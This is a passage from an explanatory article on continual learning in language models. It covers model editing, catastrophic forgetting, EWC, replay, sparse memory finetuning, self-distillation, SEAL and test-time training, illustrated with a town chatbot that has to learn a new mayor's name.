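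Asked who ran Intel on 1 March 2026, Gemma originally answered Pat Gelsinger. Astra's first edit made Gemma repeat itself. Further edits produced "Lipman", then "Lip-Lip Ling", and finally the right name, Lip-Bu Tan. Gemma also answered two reworded questions correctly, but Astra warned that the edit could affect answers about Intel's earlier chief executives.

Astra and the better versions of GPT-6.1 Sol earned two thirds of the possible reward on the factual tasks. The three open models and GPT-5.6 Sol earned nothing. Von Csefalvay and colleagues infer from such gaps that the newer models were trained for this kind of work. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who commented on Takehi's results in the Hindustan Times, likewise thought Astra could do this work only because it had trained on people's earlier experiments.

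However, the edits did little to help Gemma understand the new facts. All of Astra's final edits changed the matrix that connects the model's internal vectors with its vocabulary. To make Gemma name Mark Carney as prime minister of Canada, Astra made the first token of his name more likely in the right context. When GPT-6.1 Sol's edits for the same task were too strong, Gemma answered by repeating "Mark". IWIBench checks for the new answer and for damage to other answers, but it doesn't test whether Gemma can work out what follows from the change.

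Such edits can also depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) tested edits that made a model perform small tasks, such as naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. Claude Fable 5.1's edits reached an average accuracy of 88.5%, close to the 89.3% that the unedited model scored with 16 examples. When the prompt took a question-and-answer form that Fable had not seen, accuracy with its edits fell to 13%. On the same form, a rank-one update learned by gradient descent scored 48%, and the unedited model scored 89% with examples.

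*Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) shows that direct writing can add an ability a model lacks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed new attention heads and neurons and inserted them into the existing layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which could not multiply long numbers even with written reasoning. The modified model multiplied numbers of up to 20 digits and got every test problem right, although Claude had been able to test it only on numbers of up to 6 digits. Low-rank fine-tuning with a comparable number of examples scored 1.3% on the lengths the original model could not handle.

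Each new part contains a gate that outputs exactly zero unless the prompt has the expected form. With five of these parts added, the model made the same predictions as before on a million tokens of Wikipedia text. A developer could in principle build a similar part for the mayor of Dunmarsh. But Rivadeneira Quintero warns that these parts depend on the format of the task, so one built for "Who is the mayor of Dunmarsh?" might not activate when the resident asks for a letter to the person who runs the town hall.

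## Why new training erases old knowledge

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other subjects, unlike adding gated parts, as Claude Opus 5.5 did with Qwen. A model trained overnight on Joan Petrie's election may therefore get worse at something unrelated. This is the catastrophic forgetting in the second half of premise 3, and a model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens.

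### Two weights and two facts

Suppose the model computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and both weights start at 1. Fact A is that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and it does. Fact B is that the input (1, 0) should give 3, but the model gives 1. The developer now trains on B alone. Since x₂ is zero in B, the gradient for w₂ is zero, and only w₁ changes. It rises to 3. The model then answers B correctly, but its answer to A is 3 + 1 = 4.

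The two facts are compatible, since the weights (3, −1) fit both. But when the model trained on B alone, the loss had no term for A, so gradient descent stopped at the nearest weights that fit B. Training on both facts together finds (3, −1), because as w₁ rises to fit B, the answer to A becomes too large and the gradient from A pushes w₂ down.

Training on old examples again while learning new ones, which researchers call replay, also works. In the table, the developer alternates between the two facts, each time training until the model gets that fact right.

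| Training so far | Weights | Answer to A (should be 2) | Answer to B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| then B | (3, 1) | 4 | 3 |
| then A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| then B | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| then A | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| then B | (3, −0.5) | 2.5 | 3 |

Each round halves the remaining error. Learning B damaged A in the first round because their inputs overlap, with a dot product x·x′ of 1. If B's input had been (1, −1), the dot product would have been zero, and learning B would have left A intact without any replay.

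### Addition tables and the hippocampus

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the first decade of research on the problem. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network the 17 sums that add 1 to a digit, and then the 17 that add 2. Within five rounds of practice on the new sums, its score on the old ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was 0%.

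People forget much more slowly than networks. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the first list only gradually. Rats may be more like networks. Rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, and then after 8 seconds, took as long to relearn the 40-second interval as they had taken to learn the 8-second one. Rats that learned both intervals together could switch back quickly.

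*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposes that the human brain avoids this problem with two memory systems. The hippocampus stores a new experience at once. It then reactivates the memory many times, each time slightly changing the connections in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Because other experiences occur between these reactivations, the neocortex can absorb the new memory without losing what it already holds. This would explain why damage to the hippocampus destroys recent memories but spares old ones. In two studies of rats, damage within a day of an experience left the animals performing at chance, while later damage did much less harm.

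A chatbot that saved notes during the day and trained on them at night, mixed with older text, would work in roughly this way.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Replay requires storing old examples. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) considered replay impractical for large numbers of tasks because the store would have to grow with every task. They called the lack of a good alternative a "key barrier" to artificial general intelligence, so a version of the sceptical argument predates ChatGPT.

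Their own method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), stores no examples. A network usually has far more weights than one task requires, so many settings work equally well, and one that suits a new task may lie close to the setting that suited the old one. To find it, the developer adds a penalty to the new task's loss:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ, which comes from the Fisher information, estimates how steeply the old task's loss would rise if that weight moved. The penalty acts like springs that pull the weights back to their old values, and the springs are stiffest on the weights that matter most to the old task.

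EWC works well when the model has weights that the old facts don't depend on. Suppose the small model has a third weight, w₃, which starts at 0, and that A has the input (1, 1, 0) and B the input (1, 0, 1). Plain training on B raises w₁ and w₃ by 1 each, which changes the answer to A from 2 to 3. With EWC, F₃ is zero because the answer to A doesn't depend on w₃, so the whole change goes into w₃ and the model gets both facts right.

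The original model has no free weight because A depends equally on w₁ and w₂, so F is 1 for both. With λ = 1, training on B ends at (2, 1), which gives 3 for A and 2 for B, so both answers are wrong. With λ = 9, the answer to A is almost right at 2.2, but the answer to B is only 1.2. Training misses the solution (3, −1) because the penalty is calculated separately for each weight and doesn't account for a change in one offsetting a change in the other.

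Kirkpatrick and colleagues first tested EWC on handwritten digits, where each new task shuffled the pixels of every image in a different fixed way. With plain training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved those tasks much better but kept the network from learning new ones properly. With EWC, it could remember the old tasks and learn the new ones. They also trained a network on ten Atari games in turn, giving one point for human-level play in each game. With plain training, the total score never reached one point, whereas with EWC the network learned several games. Replaying recent experience within each game and keeping a few separate weights for each game also helped. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting on digits, though the network learns new tasks slightly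 less well.

The loss of old knowledge during new training is an example of what psychologists call the stability–plasticity problem. The more easily a network changes, the better it learns new things, but the more old knowledge it loses.

### When a network stops learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn, even when its weights are free to change. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, demonstrated this by training networks on a long series of easy tasks. In each task, a network learned to tell apart two kinds of picture, such as cats and houses, before moving on to another pair. The networks got up to 88% of test pictures right early on, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a simple linear model, or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

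Forgetting cannot explain this, because the tests covered only the current pair. In a second experiment, the researchers started with five categories of image and added five at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. At first, the network benefited from its earlier training, but after 40 categories it began to fall behind a network trained from scratch on the same images. With all 100 categories, its accuracy was 5% lower.

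The cause seems to be in the network's units. A common type of unit outputs max(0, w·x), where w is its weights and x is its input. If training makes w·x negative for every input, the unit's output and gradient are always zero, and further training cannot reactivate it. Dohare and colleagues found that a growing number of units were almost never active. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny fraction of the least-used units to random values at each step. With it, the networks kept learning for as long as the experiments ran. A simple penalty on large weights also helped in many cases.

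They did not test large language models, because a systematic study would have cost too much. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, Andrew Lampinen doubts that the problem is universal and points out that two routine techniques, layer normalization and weight decay, can reduce it. Weight decay shrinks weights, so on that the two sources agree. On normalization they disagree, since Dohare and colleagues found that it made matters worse in their networks. Lampinen also mentions researchers who blame the sudden switches between tasks in such experiments. But a simulated walking robot in one of Dohare's experiments had a single, unchanging task, and it improved for about 3 million steps before its performance collapsed. (Its own behaviour kept changing the data it learned from, so the data were not quite constant.)

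A developer who starts each new model from random weights avoids the problem, but the town hall could run into it if it trained the same model every night for ten years.

### Twenty facts, one at a time

None of these experiments involved facts in a language model. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, July 2026) tested a situation close to the town hall's. The researchers taught Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion weights, twenty invented facts one at a time. One was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10°C. For each fact, they trained a fresh low-rank update and merged it into the model's weights before training the next.

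They compared two kinds of training data. One repeated a single statement of the fact in two fixed formats. The other had 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in imagined situations, and contrasts with common beliefs. The test questions were new, and some required the model to apply the fact ("How should solid Zorvathine be made liquid?") or to combine it with other knowledge, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine vessel could hold liquid nitrogen.

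They also tried distillation from a teacher, a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt. The model was trained to match the teacher's predictions on answers written either by the teacher or by the model itself. The table shows how well the model answered questions about the first 19 facts after learning the twentieth.

| Training for every fact | Correct answers about facts 1–19 |
|---|---|
| One repeated statement | 1% |
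| Distillation along the teacher's answers | 13% |
| Distillation along the model's own answers | 27% or 31%, depending on the loss |
| 24 varied examples | 46% |

With a second set of invented facts, the figures for repeated statements and varied examples were 2.9% and 36.8%.

The obvious explanation is that a model stores a fact more firmly when it trains on varied examples. O'Neill and colleagues tested this with 24 different facts. They trained a model on each fact, with or without varied examples, then on ten more facts, again with or without varied examples, and then asked it about the first.

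| First fact | Ten later facts repeated | Ten later facts varied |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied | 7.8% | 44.2% |

How the first fact was trained made no clear difference, but changing the later facts from repeated to varied text raised accuracy by almost 38 percentage points. So for the model to recall on Friday that Petrie won, variety in the articles about her matters less than variety in the training text on the following days.

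Repetition ties an answer to the wording of a statement more than varied text does, which may be why it erases older facts. A question about an older fact can have similar wording, so training also pushes the model somewhat towards giving the newest answer to that question. The model's mistakes fit this account. When repeated statements had made it fail every question about a fact, 69% of its wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. For example, a model that learned a mayor's name and then a library's opening date might give the date when asked who the mayor is.

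Repeating one sentence also changed the weights more than the same number of training steps on varied examples did. This larger change may be a simpler explanation, and O'Neill and colleagues did not control for it.

The facts that the models failed to recall had not disappeared. Learning a fact raises the log-probability that a model gives to a plain statement of it. In the 54 cases where a model trained on repeated statements could no longer answer any question about a fact, the median case kept 69% of that rise. French describes a similar, much older finding that networks which seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, although later work showed that this is not true of all forgetting. Lampinen also cites studies in which a network's internal vectors still held information about an old task after performance on it had fallen, because most of the damage was near the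 output. But a raised probability for one sentence is indirect evidence, and O'Neill and colleagues did not show that the lost answers could be recovered from the model.

The training also made the model worse at other tasks, which is more worrying for the town hall. After training on twenty facts with varied examples, the better of the two kinds of data, the model's score on 100 unrelated questions in school mathematics, general knowledge and following format instructions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%, a loss of almost a quarter. It still could not reliably use more than half of the twenty facts.

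These results come from a small model, a short sequence and facts that mostly contradict what the model had learned in pretraining. Petrie's election would contradict much less of it. The experiment also used no replay, and mixing in ordinary web pages, as Slocum and colleagues did, might have improved the results.

### Why replay does more than a penalty

*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (Wang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect this. It analyses a single-layer transformer, in which each input word makes some answers more likely and others less likely. During training, the strengths of these effects settle towards values set by how often each word occurs with each answer in the current data. If the new data contain none of the old facts, the model's earlier knowledge affects where training starts but not where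 it ends. New training can also damage an unrelated fact about someone called Joan, because articles about other people with that name change what "Joan" predicts.

A penalty such as EWC slows the movement. In the two-weight model it also changed the final weights, and Wang and colleagues' equations include a term for this effect. They argue that the term is negligible for facts, because the old knowledge attached to a word survives only if all the weights involved count as important, and in practice some do not. In their experiments, EWC delayed forgetting, but the model ended up in the same state as without it.

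Replay, by contrast, changes the data and therefore the end point. If a share α of the training text is new, the frequencies that the model learns for a word become

(1 − α) × old frequencies + α × new frequencies

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million weights, on biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on biographies of 20,000 others. Outside developers seldom have a model's original training data to replay during new training, so the researchers prompted the old model with snippets from the new biographies and used its output as replay text. Before the second round of training, the model correctly completed about 95% of facts about the first group, judged by the first token of each answer. Afterward, it completed 59% correctly when half the training text was replay and the lower layers were frozen, and 45% when a tenth was replay. In both cases, it correctly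 completed about 94% of facts about the new people.

They also found that replaying one old biography for every person protected more knowledge than replaying two for half of the people, so replay should include as much of the old material as possible. Replay can even help a model learn the new material. A model with 1.7 billion weights that trained on a billion tokens of legal text scored 24% on general multiple-choice questions, about the same as guessing, and 24% on legal ones. With replay, it scored 42% on the general questions and 32% on the legal ones.

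The theory covers only one layer, and the controlled experiments used models of at most a billion weights. Even with the best replay, those models lost over a third of the old facts, though replaying text from the real training data would presumably protect more of them than replaying text the model generates.

### Do larger models forget less?

Models like Pythia-160M are tiny by current standards, and Lampinen thinks earlier research got scale wrong more often than any other variable. Studies of forgetting typically trained networks of a few layers on many tasks. Wider networks forget less, partly because their gradients for different tasks are closer to right angles. Two random directions in a space of 100 dimensions typically have an overlap of about 0.1, where 1 means identical. In 10,000 dimensions the overlap is about 0.01, so a training step on one fact would disturb a random other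 fact a tenth as much as in 100 dimensions. Related facts overlap far more than random ones, so facts about the mayors of Dunmarsh and Saltby will still interfere with each other.

Reducing the overlap between updates does not always help much. O'Neill and colleagues added a penalty that pushed each new low-rank update towards a right angle with the previous ones. The penalty cut the overlap, which was already below 0.01, by more than half, but accuracy on questions that applied or combined earlier facts rose only from 44.4% to 46.7%.

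Pretraining also protects a network against forgetting, and the benefit grows with scale. The idea dates back to at least 1993, when the paper *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* described a technique in which Hetherington first trained a network on a large body of items similar to those it would later learn in sequence. Lampinen's best evidence is that companies build language models in several stages with very different data, and the products would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before.

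That argument shows that a large model can keep its knowledge through a few carefully prepared training stages. It is weaker evidence about hundreds of small updates on each day's events, particularly if nobody mixes in old data or checks the results. Qwen3-4B had also been pretrained extensively, yet training it on twenty facts damaged it. A model a hundred times larger would probably be damaged less, but O'Neill and colleagues did not test one.

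### Reinforcement learning and new facts

How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) taught Qwen2.5-3B mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools. They used either fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and training made the correct ones more likely. They tried many settings of each method and compared models that had learned the new task equally well. Reinforcement learning left scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged, whereas fine-tuning lowered them, most sharply after training on mathematics.

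One explanation for why reinforcement learning erases less knowledge than fine-tuning is that a task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. Researchers illustrated this with a small network that had to show whether a handwritten digit was odd or even by answering with any digit of the same kind. For a picture of a 4, reinforcement learning let the network keep giving the even digit it already gave most often. Fine-tuning made it copy whichever even digits the labels used, and this unnecessary change erased more of its other knowledge.

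Shenfeld and colleagues measured the change as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's answers and the new model's, on questions from the new task only. This measure accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. When they gave the small network labels chosen to change it as little as possible, fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The protection therefore comes from staying close to the original model, whatever the training method.

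This helps least with new facts. Reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model already gives sometimes. A model that has never read about Joan Petrie might name her once in a million attempts, if at all, so there would be almost nothing to reward. A new fact also has no solution close to the old behaviour, because "Petrie" has to replace "Pym". Distillation on the model's own answers partly gets round this, because the teacher has read the fact. In O'Neill's experiment, this method retained about twice as much as distillation on the teacher's answers, as Shenfeld's results would suggest, but less than fine-tuning on varied examples.

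### A barrier or a cost?

The weights (3, −1) show that forgetting is not inevitable. A model forgets because of the order of its training data, even though weights that fit both the old and new facts may exist all along. But if a third fact required the input (0, 1) to give 5, no pair of weights would fit all three. A large model has a limit too, since the amount of factual knowledge it can store is roughly proportional to its number of weights. That limit applies equally to models trained on everything at once, and a developer can raise it by making the model bigger.

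Below the limit, developers can prevent forgetting if they spend enough on training. According to Dohare and colleagues, the usual way to add a large amount of new data is to discard the old network and train another on old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars for a language model. Replay, which mixes some old text into the new, is cheaper. Training takes twice as long as with new text alone if half the text is old, and 11% longer if a tenth is old. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of the field, rate replay as still competitive for pretraining despite the cost of storage. They also warn about privacy, which would matter to a town hall that had to keep residents' chats to replay them.

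Replay is easier for the company that trained the original model. Anthropic and OpenAI already have the data their models learned from, so the growing store of examples that Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw as a drawback of replay is not a major obstacle for them. A customer who fine-tunes someone else's model doesn't have that data and has to use substitutes.

Replay also preserves outdated facts. If the old text mentions Mayor Pym as often as the new text mentions Mayor Petrie, Wang's formula with α = ½ makes the model equally likely to name either one. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove or date the old articles, and do the same for every other fact that had changed. These experiments did not have this problem because the new facts were about new people or the replay text did not discuss them.

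So the second half of premise 3 is right about training only on the news, which is the method that takes the least compute. It is too strong as a claim about what developers can do at all, although it remains unclear how much old text a very large model would need to keep its earlier knowledge through years of daily updates.

Lampinen thinks the field gave this question too much attention. Replay looked impractical, so researchers developed many other ways to protect old tasks and tested them on small networks, where interference is worst. Larger models and pretraining have since reduced the problem but not eliminated it. Lampinen sees a larger gap in building on earlier learning. A model can often learn a new task from its context, but there is no general method for carrying that knowledge into later tasks.

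Experiments on forgetting mostly do not measure whether later facts take fewer examples to learn. O'Neill and colleagues counted how many of the first 19 facts a model could still recall after training on the twentieth. They gave the model 24 examples of every fact, so their results do not show whether it could have learned the twentieth from fewer examples than the first.

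## Methods designed to let models keep learning

Training on old and new text together protects what a model knows, but it takes more computation as the amount of old text grows. Several groups have developed methods that are meant to need little or no old text. To be useful at the town hall, such a method would have to let the model learn about Joan Petrie's election one night, a planning rule the next and a few hundred other things over the year. The model would also have to keep its other abilities and be able to use what it had learned.

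### Changing few weights

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) uses a layer in which different inputs mostly rely on different weights, to keep new facts from interfering with old ones. This memory layer replaces one feed-forward layer and holds a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, four heads work in parallel, and each computes a query, finds the 32 slots whose keys match it best and outputs a weighted average of their values. The calculation resembles attention, but these keys and values are weights, so they persist from one chat to the next.

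If a sentence about Petrie and a soup recipe use different slots, training on one cannot disturb the other through this layer. But some slots serve almost every sentence, perhaps by helping with grammar, and changing those would do widespread damage. To avoid them, Lin and colleagues score the slots before each step with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

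score(i) = (c(i) / Σⱼ c(j)) × ln((B + 1) / (Bᵢ + 1))

Here c(i) is the number of times the model reads slot i while processing the new text. B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary pretraining text, and Bᵢ is the number of those batches in which the model reads slot i. With 1,000 batches in the sample, a slot read in all of them scores zero, however often the model reads it while processing the new text. A slot that accounts for 1% of the reads for the new text and is read in only 4 of the sample batches scores 0.01 × ln(1001/5), or about 0.053. Training then changes only the values in the 500 highest-scoring slots, or one slot in every two thousand.

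In the main experiment, researchers taught 1,000 facts from a quiz collection to a model with 1.3 billion weights, one fact at a time, using a batch of paraphrases for each. They then tested the model on a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% after low-rank updates, but by only 11% after sparse fine-tuning, although the three methods taught the quiz facts about equally well. Sparse fine-tuning also caused much less forgetting when the researchers trained models on 1,824 Wikipedia passages in sequence.

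Choosing which slots to train is essential, because training every slot the model read while processing the new text still caused a lot of forgetting. A single fact may need very few slots. Changing 25 was enough for the model to answer that the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin received a four-year ban.

These results look much better than those of O'Neill and colleagues, whose model could not reliably use more than half of twenty facts, but this quiz was easier. Ordinary models of the same size scored about 0.36 out of 1 on it even when training had barely changed them, so they must have been able to answer many of the questions already. O'Neill and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing their facts. The quiz also tested only recall in new wording, with no questions that reversed a fact or combined two facts.

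Sparse fine-tuning also requires a memory layer, which most models lack. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) found a way to add one to a model that has already been trained. They replaced three feed-forward layers in Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights, with untrained memory layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general conversations until it recovered. They then used sparse fine-tuning to teach it quiz facts, which harmed its school mathematics less than full fine-tuning did. However, the model also learned little from full fine-tuning in this experiment, which may mean that the researchers had not found good settings for it.

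Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval already handles facts like these. They hope that sparse updates will eventually help a model get better at work such as programming, where it is hard to say which stored passage to retrieve. They have not tested this yet.

### Learning from a better-informed copy

Self-distillation tries to make a fact in the weights as useful as one in the context window. In the version by Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, one model plays two parts. The student sees only a question. The teacher sees the question together with a worked example or a relevant article. Training has three steps:

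1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher computes the probabilities that it would have given to every possible token at each point in that answer.
3. A gradient step moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

In symbols, training minimises

D( p(answer | question; θ) ‖ p(answer | question, article) )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, as in the training of Cartridges. (Swapping the two distributions worked better in practice.)

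Suppose the student writes "The mayor is Harold Pym". The teacher has read about the election, so it gives "Joan" a high probability after "is". The loss compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, so training makes "Joan" more likely even though the student never wrote it. Ordinary reinforcement learning could not do this.

The student also trains on its own sentences. The experiments in *RL's Razor* suggest that this should keep it close to its original behaviour and so limit forgetting. On a task of choosing the right software tool, the teacher's divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the worked examples. The teacher solved every problem, while the original model solved 42%.

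Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-7B could learn new facts from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, after the model's training cutoff. The articles totaled about 200,000 tokens. Some test questions were indirect, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
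| No training | 0% | 0% |
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| No training, correct article in context | 91% | 100% |

After self-distillation, the model answered from its weights nearly as well as it did with the facts in context, even on the kind of question where fine-tuned models usually do badly. This is hard to reconcile with O'Neill's experiment, in which a model trained with a similar method retained only 27 to 31% of earlier facts. The most likely explanation is that the disasters formed a single training set, whereas O'Neill taught the facts one at a time. The 98% result therefore shows how well a model can learn a set of facts at once, but is little evidence of how much it would retain after twenty more nights of training.

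Shenfeld and colleagues tested a sequence of three skills: science questions, tool use and medical reasoning. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill faded once training on the next began. With self-distillation, the model kept all three and lost little of its general ability.

Self-distillation also worked when the training data gave answers without reasoning. Olmo-3-7B-Think is a model that writes out its reasoning. Fine-tuning it on medical answers of this kind shortened its reasoning and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. Self-distillation on the same data raised accuracy to 43.7%, because the teacher still reasoned at length.

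Since the teacher is the same model, it can pass on only what it learns from its context. On the science questions, self-distillation did worse than fine-tuning in a model with 3 billion weights, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. This trend is encouraging for much larger models, which Shenfeld and colleagues did not test. The method takes about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. The student can also copy the teacher's habits, such as starting an answer with "Based on the text" when it was given no text.

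Repeating the process many times may be risky. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that long runs of self-distillation can collapse. It also cites a study of self-distillation in mathematics in which models stopped expressing uncertainty as they reasoned, and their performance on unfamiliar problems dropped by up to 40%.

### Models that write their own lessons

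In self-distillation, researchers choose the training questions. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) introduced SEAL, a method that trains a model to write its own training material.

The model reads a passage and writes five lists of its implications. Software fine-tunes the model on each list separately, using a low-rank update, and asks the updated model questions about the passage without showing it the passage. Training then reinforces the list that led to the best answers, making the model more likely to write others like it.

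Judging each list takes a lot of computation because the software has to train and test a model each time. One round tried five lists for each of 50 passages, three times per list. Those 750 small training runs took about six hours on two H100 chips. The researchers ran two rounds. The table shows how well Qwen2.5-7B then answered questions about new passages without having the text in its prompt.

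| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passages | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passages and the model's notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passages and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passages and the model's notes, after reinforcement learning (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

For a single passage, about half the improvement came from having notes at all and half from learning to write better ones. Reinforcement learning made less difference with 200 passages, adding only 2.8 points. The lead over GPT-4.1's notes on single passages is too small to mean much, although matching them is notable for a model with 7 billion weights. More than half the questions still went unanswered, even though the researchers had chosen passages the model understood easily when they were in its context.

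Zweiger and colleagues also gave the model eight passages in sequence, updating its weights after each. Its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. SEAL contains nothing to prevent this, since the reward depends only on the current passage. The reward also requires passages with questions and answers, though once trained, the model can write notes on any text. The researchers suggest that a future version could write its own exam questions while the passage is still in its context.

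In a second experiment, a model with a billion weights chose how to vary the examples in a visual puzzle and which settings to train with. After reinforcement learning, its choices led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time, up from 20%. The test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers selected because a model of this size could solve them after suitable training.

*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) applies the idea to Qwen3-8B. It notes that a model could in principle write any program that changes how it works, but SEAL lets it choose only training data and settings.

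### Updating weights while reading

Sparse fine-tuning, self-distillation and SEAL all train the model between uses. In test-time training, the model instead takes gradient steps on a text as it reads. Saka tried a simple form of this and found that the model adapted to a document's style without storing its facts. This is possibly because ordinary pretraining optimizes weights to work well when they stay fixed, and these may be a poor starting point for a model whose weights will change.

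Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, prepare the model for the updates in advance. It reads in batches of about a thousand tokens and takes a step after each:

Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η × (average of ∇ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁) over the tokens t in batch i)

Here ℓₜ is the loss on token t. Ordinary pretraining looks for starting weights W₀ that make ℓₜ(W₀) small. Tandon and colleagues instead minimise the average of ℓₜ(Wᵢ₋₁), the loss after the updates the model has made by that point in the text. Each Wᵢ₋₁ depends on W₀ through earlier gradient steps, so training requires computing gradients of gradients. In a toy model without attention, updating the weights while reading helped only slightly after ordinary pretraining, but worked almost as well as full attention after the new kind.

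The full-sized version does have attention, but only over the last 8,000 or so tokens. Earlier tokens can affect the output only through the changed weights. The updates apply to the last quarter of the model's blocks and change one feed-forward layer in each. A second feed-forward layer in each of these blocks stays fixed to protect what the model learned in pretraining.

The largest model had 3 billion weights. On books of up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted the next token slightly better than a model of the same size with full attention, and at 128,000 tokens it ran 2.7 times faster. But it could not reliably find a particular item in a long text. The table gives the results of a test of retrieving a passkey from somewhere in the text.

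| Length of text in tokens | Share within the attention window | Full attention | Test-time training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 50% | 100% | 46% |
| 32,000 | 25% | 100% | 24% |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 13% |
| 128,000 | 6.25% | 99% | 6% |

The score almost exactly matches the share of the text that the attention window still covers. The model apparently found the passkey when it was still in the window and almost never otherwise, so the weight updates preserved almost nothing about it. A model with the same short window and no updates did equally well, scoring 7% on the longest text.

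Tandon and colleagues compare their method to the way a student remembers the ideas of a first lecture but not the lecturer's opening word. Losing such details may be acceptable in someone learning a subject, but it is a serious fault in an assistant that has to remember the name Petrie. A saved note could make up for it. The changes also don't last, because the model takes about 128 steps over the longest text and then starts the next text from W₀.

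An earlier design by Sun and colleagues, *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2023), placed a small network g with changeable weights W inside a layer. As the model reads, each step reduces

‖g(k; W) − v‖²

so that g learns to produce a token's value v from its key k. If g is a single matrix, as Tandon and colleagues note, the method becomes DeltaNet, which belongs to the same family as linear attention. The linear-attention layers in recent Qwen models are therefore simple relatives of test-time training.

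### Parts that learn at different speeds

*Titans* (2025), by researchers at Google, describes a model that uses attention for recent text and a separate neural memory for older text. The memory is a small network whose weights change as the model reads, and surprising input changes them most. News that Petrie had beaten a long-serving mayor would change the weights more than a report that the council met on Tuesday. Older contents gradually decay. The design could handle more than 2 million tokens and did better than ordinary transformers with the same context window.

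Google did not publish code with the paper, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) built a small version for *Titans Revisited*. Models with the memory did better than models without it at filling in missing words and predicting which film a user would watch next. The researchers then froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new articles. After 50 passes, accuracy had changed only in the fourth decimal place, and it slowly fell with more training. They suggest that the frozen parts could not use what the memory stored. These models were tiny and read at most 512 tokens at a time, so the result does not refute the original paper, but it raises doubts about adding a learning memory to an otherwise fixed model.

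*Nested Learning* (2025) extends the idea from one memory to several. In an ordinary transformer, attention's keys and values change with every token and the feed-forward weights never change after training, with nothing in between. Behrouz and colleagues liken this to anterograde amnesia, in which people remember their lives before the condition began and can follow the present, but cannot form new lasting memories.

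Hope, the architecture that came out of this work, fills the gap with a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different intervals. Each block adds up its gradient steps and applies them every C tokens. If C is 1,000 for the fastest block and 10,000 for the slowest, a day's correspondence of 10,000 tokens updates the fastest block ten times and the slowest once. The fastest block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has stored, while the slowest keeps its contents longer. This delays forgetting but doesn't prevent it, because every block has a limited number of weights and new material eventually replaces the old.

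### The sleep framework

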